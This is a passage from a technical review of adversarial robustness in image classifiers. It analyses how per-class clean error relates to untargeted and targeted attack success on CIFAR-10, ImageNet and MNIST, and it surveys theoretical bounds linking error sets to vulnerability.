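| Adversarial training | 32.2% | 17.8 points | 70.3% | 15.8 points |

Amerehi and Healy interpret the small spread in the standard network's robust error as a sign that its classes are uniformly vulnerable. But the average robust error is 94%, which leaves little room for the classes to differ, and a smaller attack budget might well show larger differences between them.

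The adversarially trained network, which allows a better test, was fooled by the attack on 56% of the images it had classified correctly. If that rate had been the same in every class, differences in clean error would have produced a spread in robust error of only about 8 points. With 50 test images per class, chance variation would have raised the spread to about 10 points. The actual spread was 15.8 points, so the attack success rate must differ between ImageNet classes. These averages do not show whether the rate is higher for classes with more clean errors.

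Whether the disparity between classes keeps growing as models become more robust depends on how one measures it. Shah and colleagues report that their more robust models have a wider gap between the best and the worst class. The data in their table support this, with a calculated correlation of 0.87 between average score and gap across the 17 CIFAR-10 models. But if all of a model's class scores doubled, its gap would double too. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, has a correlation of −0.80 with the average score.

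Both relationships are weaker, at 0.55 for the gap and −0.64 for the Gini coefficient, when a model's robustness is measured by its accuracy under AutoAttack instead. The five ImageNet models that Shah and colleagues rated follow the same pattern. From the least to the most robust model, the gap grew from 1.13 to 1.23 while the Gini coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.30. More robust models thus tend to have larger absolute differences between classes, but their robustness is spread more evenly.

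### Attack success across all ten classes

Correlating clean error with attack success across CIFAR-10's ten classes requires each class's clean and robust accuracy in the same network. Tian and colleagues report robust accuracy for every class but clean accuracy only for cat. Accuracy under one of their black-box attacks is a reasonable substitute for clean accuracy, because the attack computes perturbations on a separate network with standard training, and few of them work on the adversarially trained one.

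A network trained with TRADES, another variant of adversarial training, misclassified 29.0% of clean cats and 32.0% of cats under the transferred attack. At least for cats, error under this weak attack is only slightly higher than the clean error it substitutes for. The images the network still classifies correctly under the weak attack are roughly those it classifies correctly when clean, so the share of them that it misclassifies under PGD approximates the attack success rate. The table gives the figures for the network with basic adversarial training.

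| Class | Error under the transferred attack | Robust error under PGD | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 31.7% | 74.7% | 63% |
| Dog | 30.8% | 61.4% | 44% |
| Bird | 29.0% | 60.9% | 45% |
| Deer | 21.1% | 63.3% | 53% |
| Horse | 17.1% | 40.5% | 28% |
| Airplane | 15.5% | 36.2% | 24% |
| Frog | 13.7% | 42.6% | 33% |
| Truck | 13.6% | 33.2% | 23% |
| Ship | 12.4% | 36.9% | 28% |
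| Automobile | 12.3% | 28.4% | 18% |

The last column and the correlations below were calculated for this report from the published accuracies; Tian and colleagues do not report them. For this network, error under the transferred attack correlates at 0.92 with robust error and at 0.84 with the approximate attack success rate. For the networks trained with TRADES, with hypersphere embedding and with a further variant called MART, the first correlation is between 0.95 and 0.97 and the second is between 0.89 and 0.90.

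Robust error includes clean error, so only the correlation between clean error and attack success rate is evidence of a link between classification error and vulnerability. That correlation is at least 0.84, well above the 0.63 needed for significance with ten classes. The rank correlation for the basic network is 0.87, so the result does not depend on the cat class alone.

The coefficient of 0.84 is still a rough estimate. With ten classes, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.96. It is also probably a little too high, because the substitute for clean error includes some images that fail only under the transferred attack. The weakness of PGD on deer and cats seems to matter little, since using the rescaled attack on the network trained with hypersphere embedding gives 0.91 instead of 0.90.

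Much of the correlation could reflect the difference between animals and vehicles. Among the six animals, the coefficients for the four networks range from 0.70 to 0.85. With only six classes, a coefficient must reach 0.81 to be significant, and only one network's does. Four vehicles are too few for a useful calculation.

Classes with more errors are usually easier to attack, but clean error does not determine which of two classes is more vulnerable. Dogs and deer are a clear exception to the usual pattern. In all four networks, dogs had the higher error under the transferred attack, but PGD succeeded more often on deer. In the basic network, PGD's success rate was 44% on dogs and 53% on deer.

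### The 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes

All of those networks had adversarial training. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) provide unusually complete data for standard training in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate small network to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as cat and dog or airplane and frog.

Their attack computes the gradient of the loss once for each correctly classified image and moves the image in a straight line in that direction. It tests 256 lengths up to an L2 distance of 5 and records the shortest one that changes the label. This gives two measures of vulnerability for each pair:

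- Susceptibility is the share of correctly classified images whose label changes at some length.
- The mean distance is the average of the shortest successful lengths.

A straight line may miss a closer part of the decision boundary, so the recorded distance is an upper bound on the true one. Neither measure includes images that the network misclassified before the attack.

Cat and dog had the highest test error, at 17.4%, and the shortest mean distance, at 0.35. Automobile and horse had the lowest error, at 1.2%, and the longest distance, at 1.47. Sutton and colleagues studied random noise and did not correlate error with vulnerability, but their tables contain the data needed to do so. The averages and coefficients here are again this report's own calculations from the results on test images.

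| Pairs | Number | Mean error | Mean distance | Mean susceptibility | Error and distance | Error and susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 15 | 10.0% | 0.61 | 97.1% | −0.74 | −0.16 |
| One animal, one vehicle | 24 | 3.7% | 1.16 | 86.5% | −0.56 | 0.03 |
| Two vehicles | 6 | 4.6% | 1.04 | 84.6% | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| All pairs | 45 | 5.9% | 0.96 | 89.8% | −0.84 | 0.49 |

The last two columns are Pearson coefficients. A negative value for distance means the boundary is closer to the images of pairs the network confuses more often. This holds over all 45 pairs and within each of the three groups, so the difference between animals and vehicles cannot fully explain it.

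Susceptibility gives a different result. Its correlation of 0.49 over all pairs comes entirely from the difference between the groups, and within them it largely disappears. (The paper's text gives an average test susceptibility of 79.5%, but its table averages 89.8%, and the coefficients use the table.)

The likely reason is the attack's maximum length of 5, ten times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. This let it change the label of nearly every image in the animal pairs. Where it failed, the straight line it followed had probably missed the boundary, even though the image may have been close to it. Mean distance, unlike the success rate, has no fixed upper limit.

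The selection effect could matter here too, because the distance leaves out misclassified images, and hard pairs have more of them. Measuring the distance on training images largely avoids this problem, because the networks classified at least 98.7% of them correctly in every pair. The mean distance for these images was still only 0.40 for cat and dog, against 1.50 for automobile and horse. Over all 45 pairs, the correlation between test error and the distance of the training images is about −0.8. When a network makes more mistakes on new images of two classes, the boundary also tends to lie closer to the images it has already learned to classify.

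Averaging each class over its nine pairs allows the ten classes to be compared. Cat has the highest error (9.2%) and the shortest distance (0.74). The correlation between error and distance is −0.89 for both the raw values and their ranks. Deer is again more vulnerable than expected from its error. Its average error is lower than dog's (7.1% against 7.7%), but its distance is also shorter (0.79 against 0.90). Finding the same exception in networks with standard training and with a different norm makes it less likely to be an accident of one attack.

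These correlations deserve less confidence than 45 data points would normally justify, because each class appears in nine pairs. Each pair also has its own network, and one that happened to train badly could make more errors and place its boundary closer to the images, even if its two classes were no harder to tell apart than others.

### Cause and generality

A correlation between clean error and attack success does not show whether either causes the other. A decision boundary that runs close to many images of a class could cause both. Ordinary variation between images would then put some of them on the wrong side, and an attacker could easily push others across.

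In networks with adversarial training, vulnerability could also cause the clean errors. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, clean error on cats was 16% with standard training, and it rose to about 51% with adversarial training if cat was still the worst class. Accuracy on clean cat images may have fallen because adversarial training could not produce a boundary that protected them. This cannot explain the results for the 45 pairs, because Sutton and colleagues used only standard training, but it could explain part of the correlation in Tian and colleagues' networks.

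These measurements also don't show which property of a class matters. Cats resemble dogs and appear in many poses and against cluttered backgrounds, and each of these properties could raise both clean error and attack success. Separating their effects requires changing one property while keeping the others fixed.

Nearly all the evidence for a correlation comes from one set of ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images. On ImageNet, the published averages show that classes differ in clean error and in attack success, but not that the same classes do badly on both.

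ImageNet's labels are a further complication. When Amerehi and Healy scored their standard network against corrected labels that allow more than one right answer per image, the standard deviation of class error fell from 15.7 to 12.8 points. Changing the labels alone therefore removed a third of the variance between classes. Some classes with many apparent errors may just have poor labels, which would not obviously make them easier to attack.

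A direct test would compare each class's clean error with its attack success rate across all 1,000 classes, at a budget where the attack succeeds about half the time. Amerehi and Healy's adversarially trained network would be suitable, because the attack succeeds against it 56% of the time.

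## Source and target classes in targeted attacks

In targeted attacks, a class with many errors on clean images may be an easy source, meaning that an attacker can easily get its images classified as other classes, or an easy target, meaning that an attacker can easily get images of other classes assigned to it. On handwritten digits, the easiest sources tend to be hard targets.

### Success matrices for handwritten digits

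*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) contains an early matrix of targeted success rates. Its attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. At each step, the attack computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of brightening each pixel on each class's score. For every pair of pixels, it calculates α, the sum of their effects on the target's score, and β, the sum of their effects on the scores of all the other classes. Among the pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it picks the one with the largest α × |β| and sets both pixels to full brightness. It repeats this until the network gives the target label or 14.5% of the pixels have changed.

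Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 10,000 MNIST test images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn. About 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. As sources, 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, while 1 and 7 were very hard.

A success rate of 97% leaves little room for differences between digits, so Papernot and colleagues also defined a measure of hardness that covers many pixel limits at once. For source s and target t it is

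H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε the average share of pixels changed at that rate. They estimated it from nine pixel limits between 0.3% and 38.3%. The resulting matrix looks much like the matrix of average distortions, in which 1 was the target that took the most changes.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran the same kind of attack on another MNIST network, changing at most 15% of the pixels, and reported the success rate for all 90 source-target pairs. On average, only 26% of attempts succeeded. This may be because the attack in their worked example changes pixels one at a time, which Papernot and colleagues had rejected as too restrictive. The lower average leaves more room for success rates to differ between digits.

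| Digit | Targeted success as source | Targeted success as target | Untargeted success, single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.2% | 0.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 9.7% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 44.8% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 19.6% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 19.6% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 35.4% | 1.7% | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21.3% | 38.6% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 22.8% | 47.9% | 84.2% |
| 9 | 40.3% | 15.7% | 99.1% |

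The two targeted columns are averages over the nine other digits. Wei and colleagues report an average of 12.0% for 5 as a source, but the nine cells in its row average 20.0%. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wei and colleagues calculated no correlations, but in their figures a digit's success rate as a source and its success rate as a target have a correlation of −0.72. This is partly because a digit is never its own target, so a digit that is an easy target has one fewer easy target when it is the source. Without that effect, the correlation is about −0.6, just short of statistical significance for ten classes.

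Within a pair of classes, the attack can succeed far more often in one direction than in the other. It turned 94.4% of the 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of the 7s into 9s. Across the 45 pairs, the success rates in the two directions have a correlation of about −0.4, so a pair that is easy to attack in one direction tends to be hard in the other.

Some of this asymmetry may arise because the attack can only brighten pixels, and MNIST digits are white on black. The attack can easily add strokes to a 1, but it cannot erase strokes to turn another digit into a 1. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that only darkens pixels, and its success rate was 64.7%. The limit on erasing strokes does not explain the results for 7 and 9, however. With a pen, it is easier to turn a 7 into a 9 than a 9 into a 7, but the attack turned 9s into 7s more easily.

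The ranking of sources is more stable than the ranking of targets. The single-step attack in the last column has no target and can both brighten and darken pixels, yet the ranking of sources under it is almost the same as under the targeted attack (the correlation is 0.90, or 0.96 for ranks). In Wei and colleagues' experiments, digit 1 was also among the easiest sources after one, ten and 30 training passes over the data. The easiest targets changed more, from 8 after one pass to 2, 3 and 8 after ten, and then to 2, 4 and 5 after 30. However, the most vulnerable source digits were very different between networks built with two software packages, Caffe and Torch.

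The two papers' results are much more similar for source classes than for target classes. In both, digits 1 and 9 are easy sources and 2 is a hard one. Digit 0 was an easy target for Papernot and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues reached it in fewer than 1% of attempts.

Neither paper gives clean errors by digit, so the link between clean error and vulnerability cannot be tested directly from their results. The link is unlikely to be strong on MNIST, though. In the standard MNIST network that Tian and colleagues trained, the best and worst digits were only one percentage point apart in clean accuracy, while success rates by source in the table above range from 8% to 53%. The digit 1, the easiest source to attack, is also usually one of the digits that networks misread least.

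Papernot and colleagues followed the class probabilities during their attacks and found that hard source-target pairs needed more changes before the image left its source class. Once it had left, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for every pair. They suggest that a pair's difficulty depends on how confidently the network classifies the source class. If classes with many clean errors are also classified with low confidence, they should be easy sources. But Papernot and colleagues report neither confidence nor error for each digit, so this remains a suggestion.

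### Why an easy source can be a hard target

In a simple picture of the decision boundary, the model confuses two classes more often if they lie close together, and an attacker needs only a small perturbation to move an input from either class to the other. A class with many clean errors is therefore both an easy source and an easy target, at least for attacks between it and its neighbours.

The boundary may also lie nearer to one class than to the other. Suppose a typical cat and a typical dog are six units apart, with the boundary halfway, so each needs a push of three units to change label. If the boundary moves one unit towards the dogs, a cat needs a push of four units to be classified as a dog, but a dog needs only two to be classified as a cat. The model now also misclassifies more clean dog inputs and fewer clean cat inputs. Dog therefore has a higher clean error than cat, and is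 an easier source and a harder target.

The shape of a class's region also matters. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, whose attack changes between one and five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, reports that on one network ships were fairly easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were fairly hard to turn into ships. It suggests that the region is long and thin, with the natural images close to its edge. A small change can then move an image out of the region, while few changes to images outside would move them into it. Such a class can still have few clean errors if its natural images stay inside the region, and ship is usually one of the CIFAR-10 classes with the fewest errors. Digit 1, which varies little from one writer to the next, may be similar.

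A class with many clean errors is an easy source when it lies close to another class or when the boundary between them is off-centre. Only a thin region breaks this link between clean error and being an easy source. Closeness also makes such a class an easier target, but an off-centre boundary makes it a harder one. Clean error should therefore be a better guide to sources than to targets.

### High-error classes as sources

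On CIFAR-10, the evidence about sources mostly fits this expectation. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked 500 test images on each of three networks by altering one pixel. They tried to change the label first to any wrong label and then to each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The hardest source class to attack was truck on AllConv and Network in Network, and automobile on VGG-16. Both classes have few clean errors in most CIFAR-10 networks.

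The numbers behind this are small. The targeted one-pixel attack succeeded in 2.9% of attempts on AllConv (about 130 successes), 5.9% on Network in Network (about 270) and 22.8% on VGG-16 (about 1,030). Those successes were spread over 90 pairs of classes. On AllConv a typical pair had only one or two, so a class could easily look hard by chance. Ships in the earlier one-pixel experiment are also a counterexample, since they were an easy source class despite having few clean errors.

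The best source can also depend on the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes attacks computed on one model and tried on others. When the target was "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. When the target was "beetle", success ranged from 51% on terriers to 16% on fungi. Monkeys were not the best source for every target.

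The untargeted results in the previous section are the strongest evidence about source classes, since an untargeted attacker also tries to move an image out of its class. In those results, clean error and attack success had a correlation of at least 0.84 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Wei and colleagues' results on digits suggest that source classes keep roughly the same order, from easiest to hardest to attack, when the attacker has to reach a particular label. Classes with many clean errors are therefore probably easier sources on CIFAR-10, especially when the target is a similar class, but there is no sign of a link between clean error and attack success on MNIST.

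### High-error classes as targets

Medi and colleagues compared classes across six designs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On clean images, bird, deer and dog had the lowest accuracy, but the networks mislabeled relatively few images from other classes as any of these three. Cat and airplane had the highest false positive scores, meaning they received the largest shares of all wrong labels. Cat also had the highest false positive score on images with blur, noise and other ordinary corruptions.

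Under an untargeted PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8, the networks correctly classified fewer deer than any other class and mislabeled many images of other classes as cat. Medi and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 2. These attacks succeeded less often with deer as the target than with cat, even though deer had lost the most images to the untargeted attack.

Cat is oddly missing from the list of classes with low accuracy, even though it was the worst class in most of the other CIFAR-10 studies. The paper gives an unusual accuracy formula under which no class can fall below the model's overall accuracy, because a class's missed images and false positives cannot together exceed the model's total errors. But Medi and colleagues place three classes below overall accuracy, so their chart probably shows ordinary accuracy per class, and the formula does not explain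 why cat is missing.

The boundary may be off-centre. A network that favours the label "cat" when it is unsure about an animal gets more cats right and more deer, dogs and birds wrong, so cat has fewer clean errors than usual and is an easier target. Medi and colleagues suggest instead that cats vary so much in appearance that the region labelled "cat" has a complex shape that an attacker can reach from almost anywhere. Neither explanation has been tested. Retraining the network with a small penalty on the label "cat" and checking whether the false positives move to other classes could distinguish between them.

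In Wang and colleagues' one-pixel attacks, the hardest target class was bird on AllConv, truck on Network in Network and ship on VGG-16. Bird usually has many errors on clean images, while truck and ship have few. The numbers are again small, but the results don't support the idea that classes with many errors are easy targets.

A target's difficulty also depends on the model. On CIFAR-100, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reached the target "road" least often on a ResNet and most often on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack did not use the attacked model's own gradients, so some of the difference may come from how well the perturbations transferred between models.

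Clean error therefore seems a poor guide to which classes are easy targets. A class's false positives on clean images look more promising, roughly as one would expect, since these are images the network mistakes for that class even without an attack. The direct evidence is thin, however, because in their text Medi and colleagues compare only cat and deer, on one network and at one budget.

### Which pairs of classes are easiest to confuse

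A targeted attack depends on both the source and the target class, while clean error and false positives describe one class at a time. On natural images, attacks mostly make models confuse similar classes. Tian and colleagues plotted confusion matrices of attacked images for their six datasets and found all of them roughly symmetric. The pairs that stood out, such as cat and dog, had similar shapes or belonged to the same broader group. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, few errors crossed between groups.

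Mei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpreting and Utilizing Symmetry Property in Adversarial Examples*, measured what share of each class's adversarial examples were classified as each of the other classes. Every class was vulnerable mainly to particular other classes, and some pairs had the same share in both directions. Cao, Si and colleagues (2022), in *ABCAttack*, used an attack that needs only the model's output probabilities and found that similar-looking classes are easier to turn into each other.

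Confusions between classes on clean CIFAR-10 images follow much the same pattern. Part of this resemblance is automatic, because the confusion matrix for attacked images also includes errors the model makes without an attack. For cats in Tian and colleagues' basic adversarially trained network, these may make up about two fifths of the errors under PGD.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, avoided this overlap by using only the 19,025 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classified correctly. They computed perturbations on one model, with PGD or with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and tested them on the others. This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the one they were computed on.

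In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the model's five most probable classes for the unaltered image, and in 60% it was among the top three. The count in the paper's text gives 75% for the top five, but its table gives 71%. The correct class always ranks first, so only four of the 999 wrong classes can be in the top five. A wrong label chosen at random would be one of those four 0.4% of the time.

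The wrong labels also often came from the same broad group as the original class. Of the adversarial examples made from dogs and other canines, 84.6% were labeled as another canine class. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so random labels would stay in the group only 13% of the time. The effect is larger relative to chance for cats and other felines, which have 13 classes. Of those examples, 51.3% stayed in the group, compared with 1.2% by chance.

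These results are the best evidence here that attacks tend to follow confusions the model is already close to making. The model might well have chosen its second- or third-ranked class if the image had been slightly different, although the results do not involve a clean confusion matrix. The evidence is limited by the large PGD budget, which was 38 on the scale from 0 to 255, almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The sample also leaves out the difficult images on which clean errors occur, because all seven models had to classify every image correctly.

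Ozbulak and colleagues studied which classes examples end up in under untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. This does not quite measure how often an attacker can reach a chosen label, because an untargeted attack usually stops in the first wrong class it meets. If nearly all attacked cats become dogs, the matrix gives little indication of how many could have become frogs. *One pixel attack* and its follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), still treat such counts as useful, and the latter describes them as an indirect map of the distances between classes. It also suggests that an attacker could reach a distant class in two stages, through a nearer one, though the two perturbations together might exceed the budget.

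In Wang and colleagues' one-pixel experiments, the untargeted and targeted matrices looked alike. On VGG-16, for example, a targeted attack could often turn dogs into cats but hardly ever into ships. The vulnerable class pairs were mostly the same when the attack could change only pixels of the object, but they no longer stood out when it had to change a background pixel. This suggests that the pattern depends on what the objects look like and not just on the scenes around them. But Wang and colleagues compared the matrices by eye, and the attack succeeded much less often on backgrounds (18.2% against 41.6% for untargeted attacks on VGG-16), which would have made any pattern there harder to see.

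Wei and colleagues' results on digits show that an untargeted matrix can be a poor guide to targeted attacks. Their untargeted attack turned 69.1% of the 0s into 5s and 6.7% into 2s. Their targeted attack succeeded on 14.7% of the 0s when the target was 5 and on 97.0% when it was 2. Across all 90 pairs of classes, the two attacks' success rates have a correlation of 0.36. The attacks also differed in method, since one changed every pixel slightly in a single step and the other changed a few pixels completely. Wang and colleagues used the same search method for both kinds of attack, which may be why their matrices agree better.

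The untargeted digit matrix is not symmetric either. Across pairs of digits, the correlation between the two directions is only 0.05, and 73% of the successful attacks ended in three labels, 8, 5 and 2. A single large step may carry an image well past the nearest boundary, into whatever label the network gives to unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network that labelled noisy images "frog" behaved similarly.

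The best test would compare a network's clean confusion matrix with the targeted success rates for the images it had classified correctly, but none of these papers reports both. For natural images, the available evidence suggests that the easiest confusions to produce are those the model is already prone to. This evidence is strongest for attacks that accept any wrong label. The digit results show that the pattern need not hold for every dataset or attack.

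### Predicting targets from distances between classes

If attacks follow closeness, it should be possible to predict the likely wrong labels without running an attack. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to do this from the distances between classes. They compared four measures:

- the distance between class centres after t-SNE, a method that flattens the data into two dimensions
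- the ordinary straight-line distance between class centres in the full space
- the same distance adjusted for the angle between the centres
- the "hopping distance", which links every image to its nearest neighbours and counts how many links lead from an image of one class to an image of another

Their method turns these distances into predictions in three steps. It first discards any pair of classes further apart than a limit that Pan and colleagues call the forbidden distance, which they assume an attack cannot cross. It then gives each remaining wrong class a probability proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance. Finally, it adds up the probabilities that each class receives from all the others and predicts the k classes with the highest totals as targets. The hopping distance did best at narrowing down the possible labels, so Pan and colleagues used it for their main results.

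The accuracy of the predictions was tested on untargeted attacks made with the fast gradient sign method, with four classes named as likely targets.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the predicted targets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98% | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 89% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 82% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified ImageNet network | 72% | 94.4% |

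Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing. Pan and colleagues give no baseline, so their figures are hard to judge. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the ten classes, any four classes would account for 40% of them, so 55.3% on MNIST is only a modest improvement. In Wei and colleagues' MNIST experiment with the same attack, the four most common wrong labels accounted for 78% of the successes. If the errors of Pan and colleagues' network were equally uneven, a good prediction could have done considerably better than 55.3%.

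The high CIFAR-10 scores could have a cause other than distance. As the perturbation grew, the wrong labels on both CIFAR-10 networks first became more varied and then less so. Pan and colleagues attribute the later decline to images that regained their correct label under a larger perturbation, such as a frog that the network labelled "deer" at one strength and "frog" again at twice that strength. But variety would also decline if strong perturbations pushed most images into a few labels. Naming four classes would then be enough for a high score, even if distance had little to do with which classes they were. A comparison with four classes chosen by their clean false positives would be a fairer test of what the distances add.

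Pan and colleagues attribute the weak result on MNIST to the clear separation between the digits, which makes almost every class a possible target. On CIFAR-10 the classes overlap, and the method can use the overlaps to predict targets. If this explanation is right, distances predict targets best on datasets where the model also makes many errors on clean inputs.

Papernot and colleagues had earlier proposed a prediction for single images, the adversarial distance. It uses only the first step of their attack and equals one minus the share of pixels, or pairs of pixels, whose brightening would help reach the target. An image with few useful pixels is therefore far from that target. The average distances for pairs of MNIST digits formed a matrix similar to the one for hardness. The adversarial distance can differ between the two directions of a pair, unlike a distance between class centres.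 This matters on a dataset where 9s become 7s more than four times as often as 7s become 9s.

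## What theory says about error rate and vulnerability

On CIFAR-10, classes with more errors on clean images are usually easier to attack. Several mathematical results show why this link could arise and, under simplifying assumptions, how strong it would be. They also show how it can fail, mainly because images vary more in some classes than in others.

### Error sets in high dimension

The error set of the class "cat" is every point in image space that the model does not label "cat". *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) defines it for any class k as B = {x : C(x) ≠ k}. Clean error is the share of the class's images inside B. Robust error at budget r also counts images within distance r of B.

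In two or three dimensions, a set can contain 1% of a cloud of points and still be far from most of the others, but this is much harder in high dimension. Suppose the images of a class form a Gaussian cloud, in which each of the n pixel values varies independently around its average with standard deviation σ. Nearly all the images then lie about σ√n from the centre, close to the surface of a sphere. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one takes as north, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of it must pass close to the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical image is about 55σ from the centre of the cloud but only about 2.3σ from that plane.

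The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to error sets of any shape. Of all the sets that contain a given share of the cloud, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest images within any given distance. If the clean error is e, then

robust error at budget r ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z and r is an L2 distance. For a half-space the two sides are equal, which also gives the attack success rate.

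| Clean error | Budget | Lowest possible robust error | Attack success rate, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | σ | 9.2% | 8% |
| 10% | σ | 38.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 2σ | 37.2% | 37% |
| 10% | 2σ | 76.4% | 74% |

The last column leaves out clean errors, so the difference in attack success at a budget of σ does not come from counting them. If two classes have flat boundaries and the same σ, the one with more clean errors has the higher attack success rate at every budget.

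### Errors in noise around one image

The same geometry applies to noisy copies of a single image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear model. If it mislabels a share μ of the copies, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. For noise with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' early finding that adversarial changes cause far more errors than much larger random ones.

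Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

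However, the half-space formula can miss the closest error when it is applied to a single wrong label. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a closer error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

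These results provide little direct evidence about classes, because they concern errors on noisy images, and noise can change which classes look hard, as it did in Benz and colleagues' experiment.

### Bounds for a whole class

Dohmatob proved a bound for each class that does not require a Gaussian cloud. The images of class k only have to concentrate in a similar way, with a scale σₖ that he calls the natural noise level. This covers distributions that fall away from a single peak at least as fast as a Gaussian, as well as even distributions over a sphere. For a class with clean error e, he defines a critical budget,

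rₖ = σₖ √(2 ln(1/e)).

When the attack budget r exceeds the critical budget rₖ, accuracy under attack is at most exp(−(r − rₖ)²/(2σₖ²)). At twice the critical budget, this accuracy is no higher than the clean error. For L∞ attacks, the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n.

This more general bound gives a weaker guarantee. Its critical budget is 3.0σₖ for a class with 1% clean error and 2.1σₖ for one with 10%, so it adds nothing at a budget of σₖ, where the Gaussian bound already separates the two classes clearly.

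The critical budget also depends far more on a class's spread σₖ than on its clean error. Reducing clean error from 10% to 0.1% raises the budget by only 73%, while doubling σₖ at the same clean error doubles it. A varied class with many errors can therefore have a higher critical budget than a compact class with very few.

Dohmatob tested the prediction on an MNIST network with 98% clean accuracy. As the L∞ budget grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, which is consistent with the bound. This is weak support, since many networks could produce such a curve without satisfying the bound's assumptions, and he did not compare results across digits. He acknowledges that a more extensive study is needed.

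Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound in which clean error plays no part. With pixel values between 0 and 1, all possible images fill an n-dimensional cube. If the model gives the label of class c to no more than half the cube, the other labels fill at least half, and in high dimension almost every point of the cube lies close to a set that large. Let U be the highest density of the class, where a class spread evenly over the cube has a density of 1. The share of its images that are misclassified or within L2 distance r of an error is at least

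1 − U × exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

This form comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a typo in the original theorem. With U = 1 and r = 1, the share is 99.3%, even for a model that makes no errors on clean inputs.

Classes can still differ in U. Shafahi and colleagues interpret a low U as a sign of visual complexity and argue that complex classes are more susceptible to attack. To support this, they enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, so each had about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 was still far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. But they compared two datasets and did not test whether complex classes within either dataset were easier to attack than simple ones.

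The two bounds seem to conflict on how spread affects vulnerability, but both can be right, because the effect on a real class depends on whether wider spread also brings it closer to other classes. In Dohmatob's bound, a wider class is less vulnerable at a given clean error, because fewer of its images lie within a fixed distance of the error set. In Shafahi and colleagues' bound, it is more vulnerable, because it fills more of a cube of fixed size and must come closer to regions with other labels.

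### Targeted attacks

The isoperimetric inequality holds for any set, so it applies to the region labelled "dog" as well as to the whole error set for cats. If the cats form a Gaussian cloud and the model labels 1% of them "dog", at least 9.2% lie inside the dog region or within σ of it. If the model labels only 0.1% of them "dog", the minimum is 1.8%. Each cell of the clean confusion matrix therefore sets a lower limit on how often a perfect targeted attack ends in that cell, counting images that were already misclassified that way. This gives a mathematical reason to expect attacks to follow existing confusions.

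Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a theorem in June 2026 that does not depend on existing confusions between classes. It extends Shafahi and colleagues' argument to every pair of source class i and target class j. The theorem assumes that the density of the source class is at most Uᵢ and that every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however many pixels the images have. Then, with probability at least 1 − Uᵢ exp(−πr²), the classifier already gives an image of class i the label j, or a change only somewhat longer than r makes it do so.

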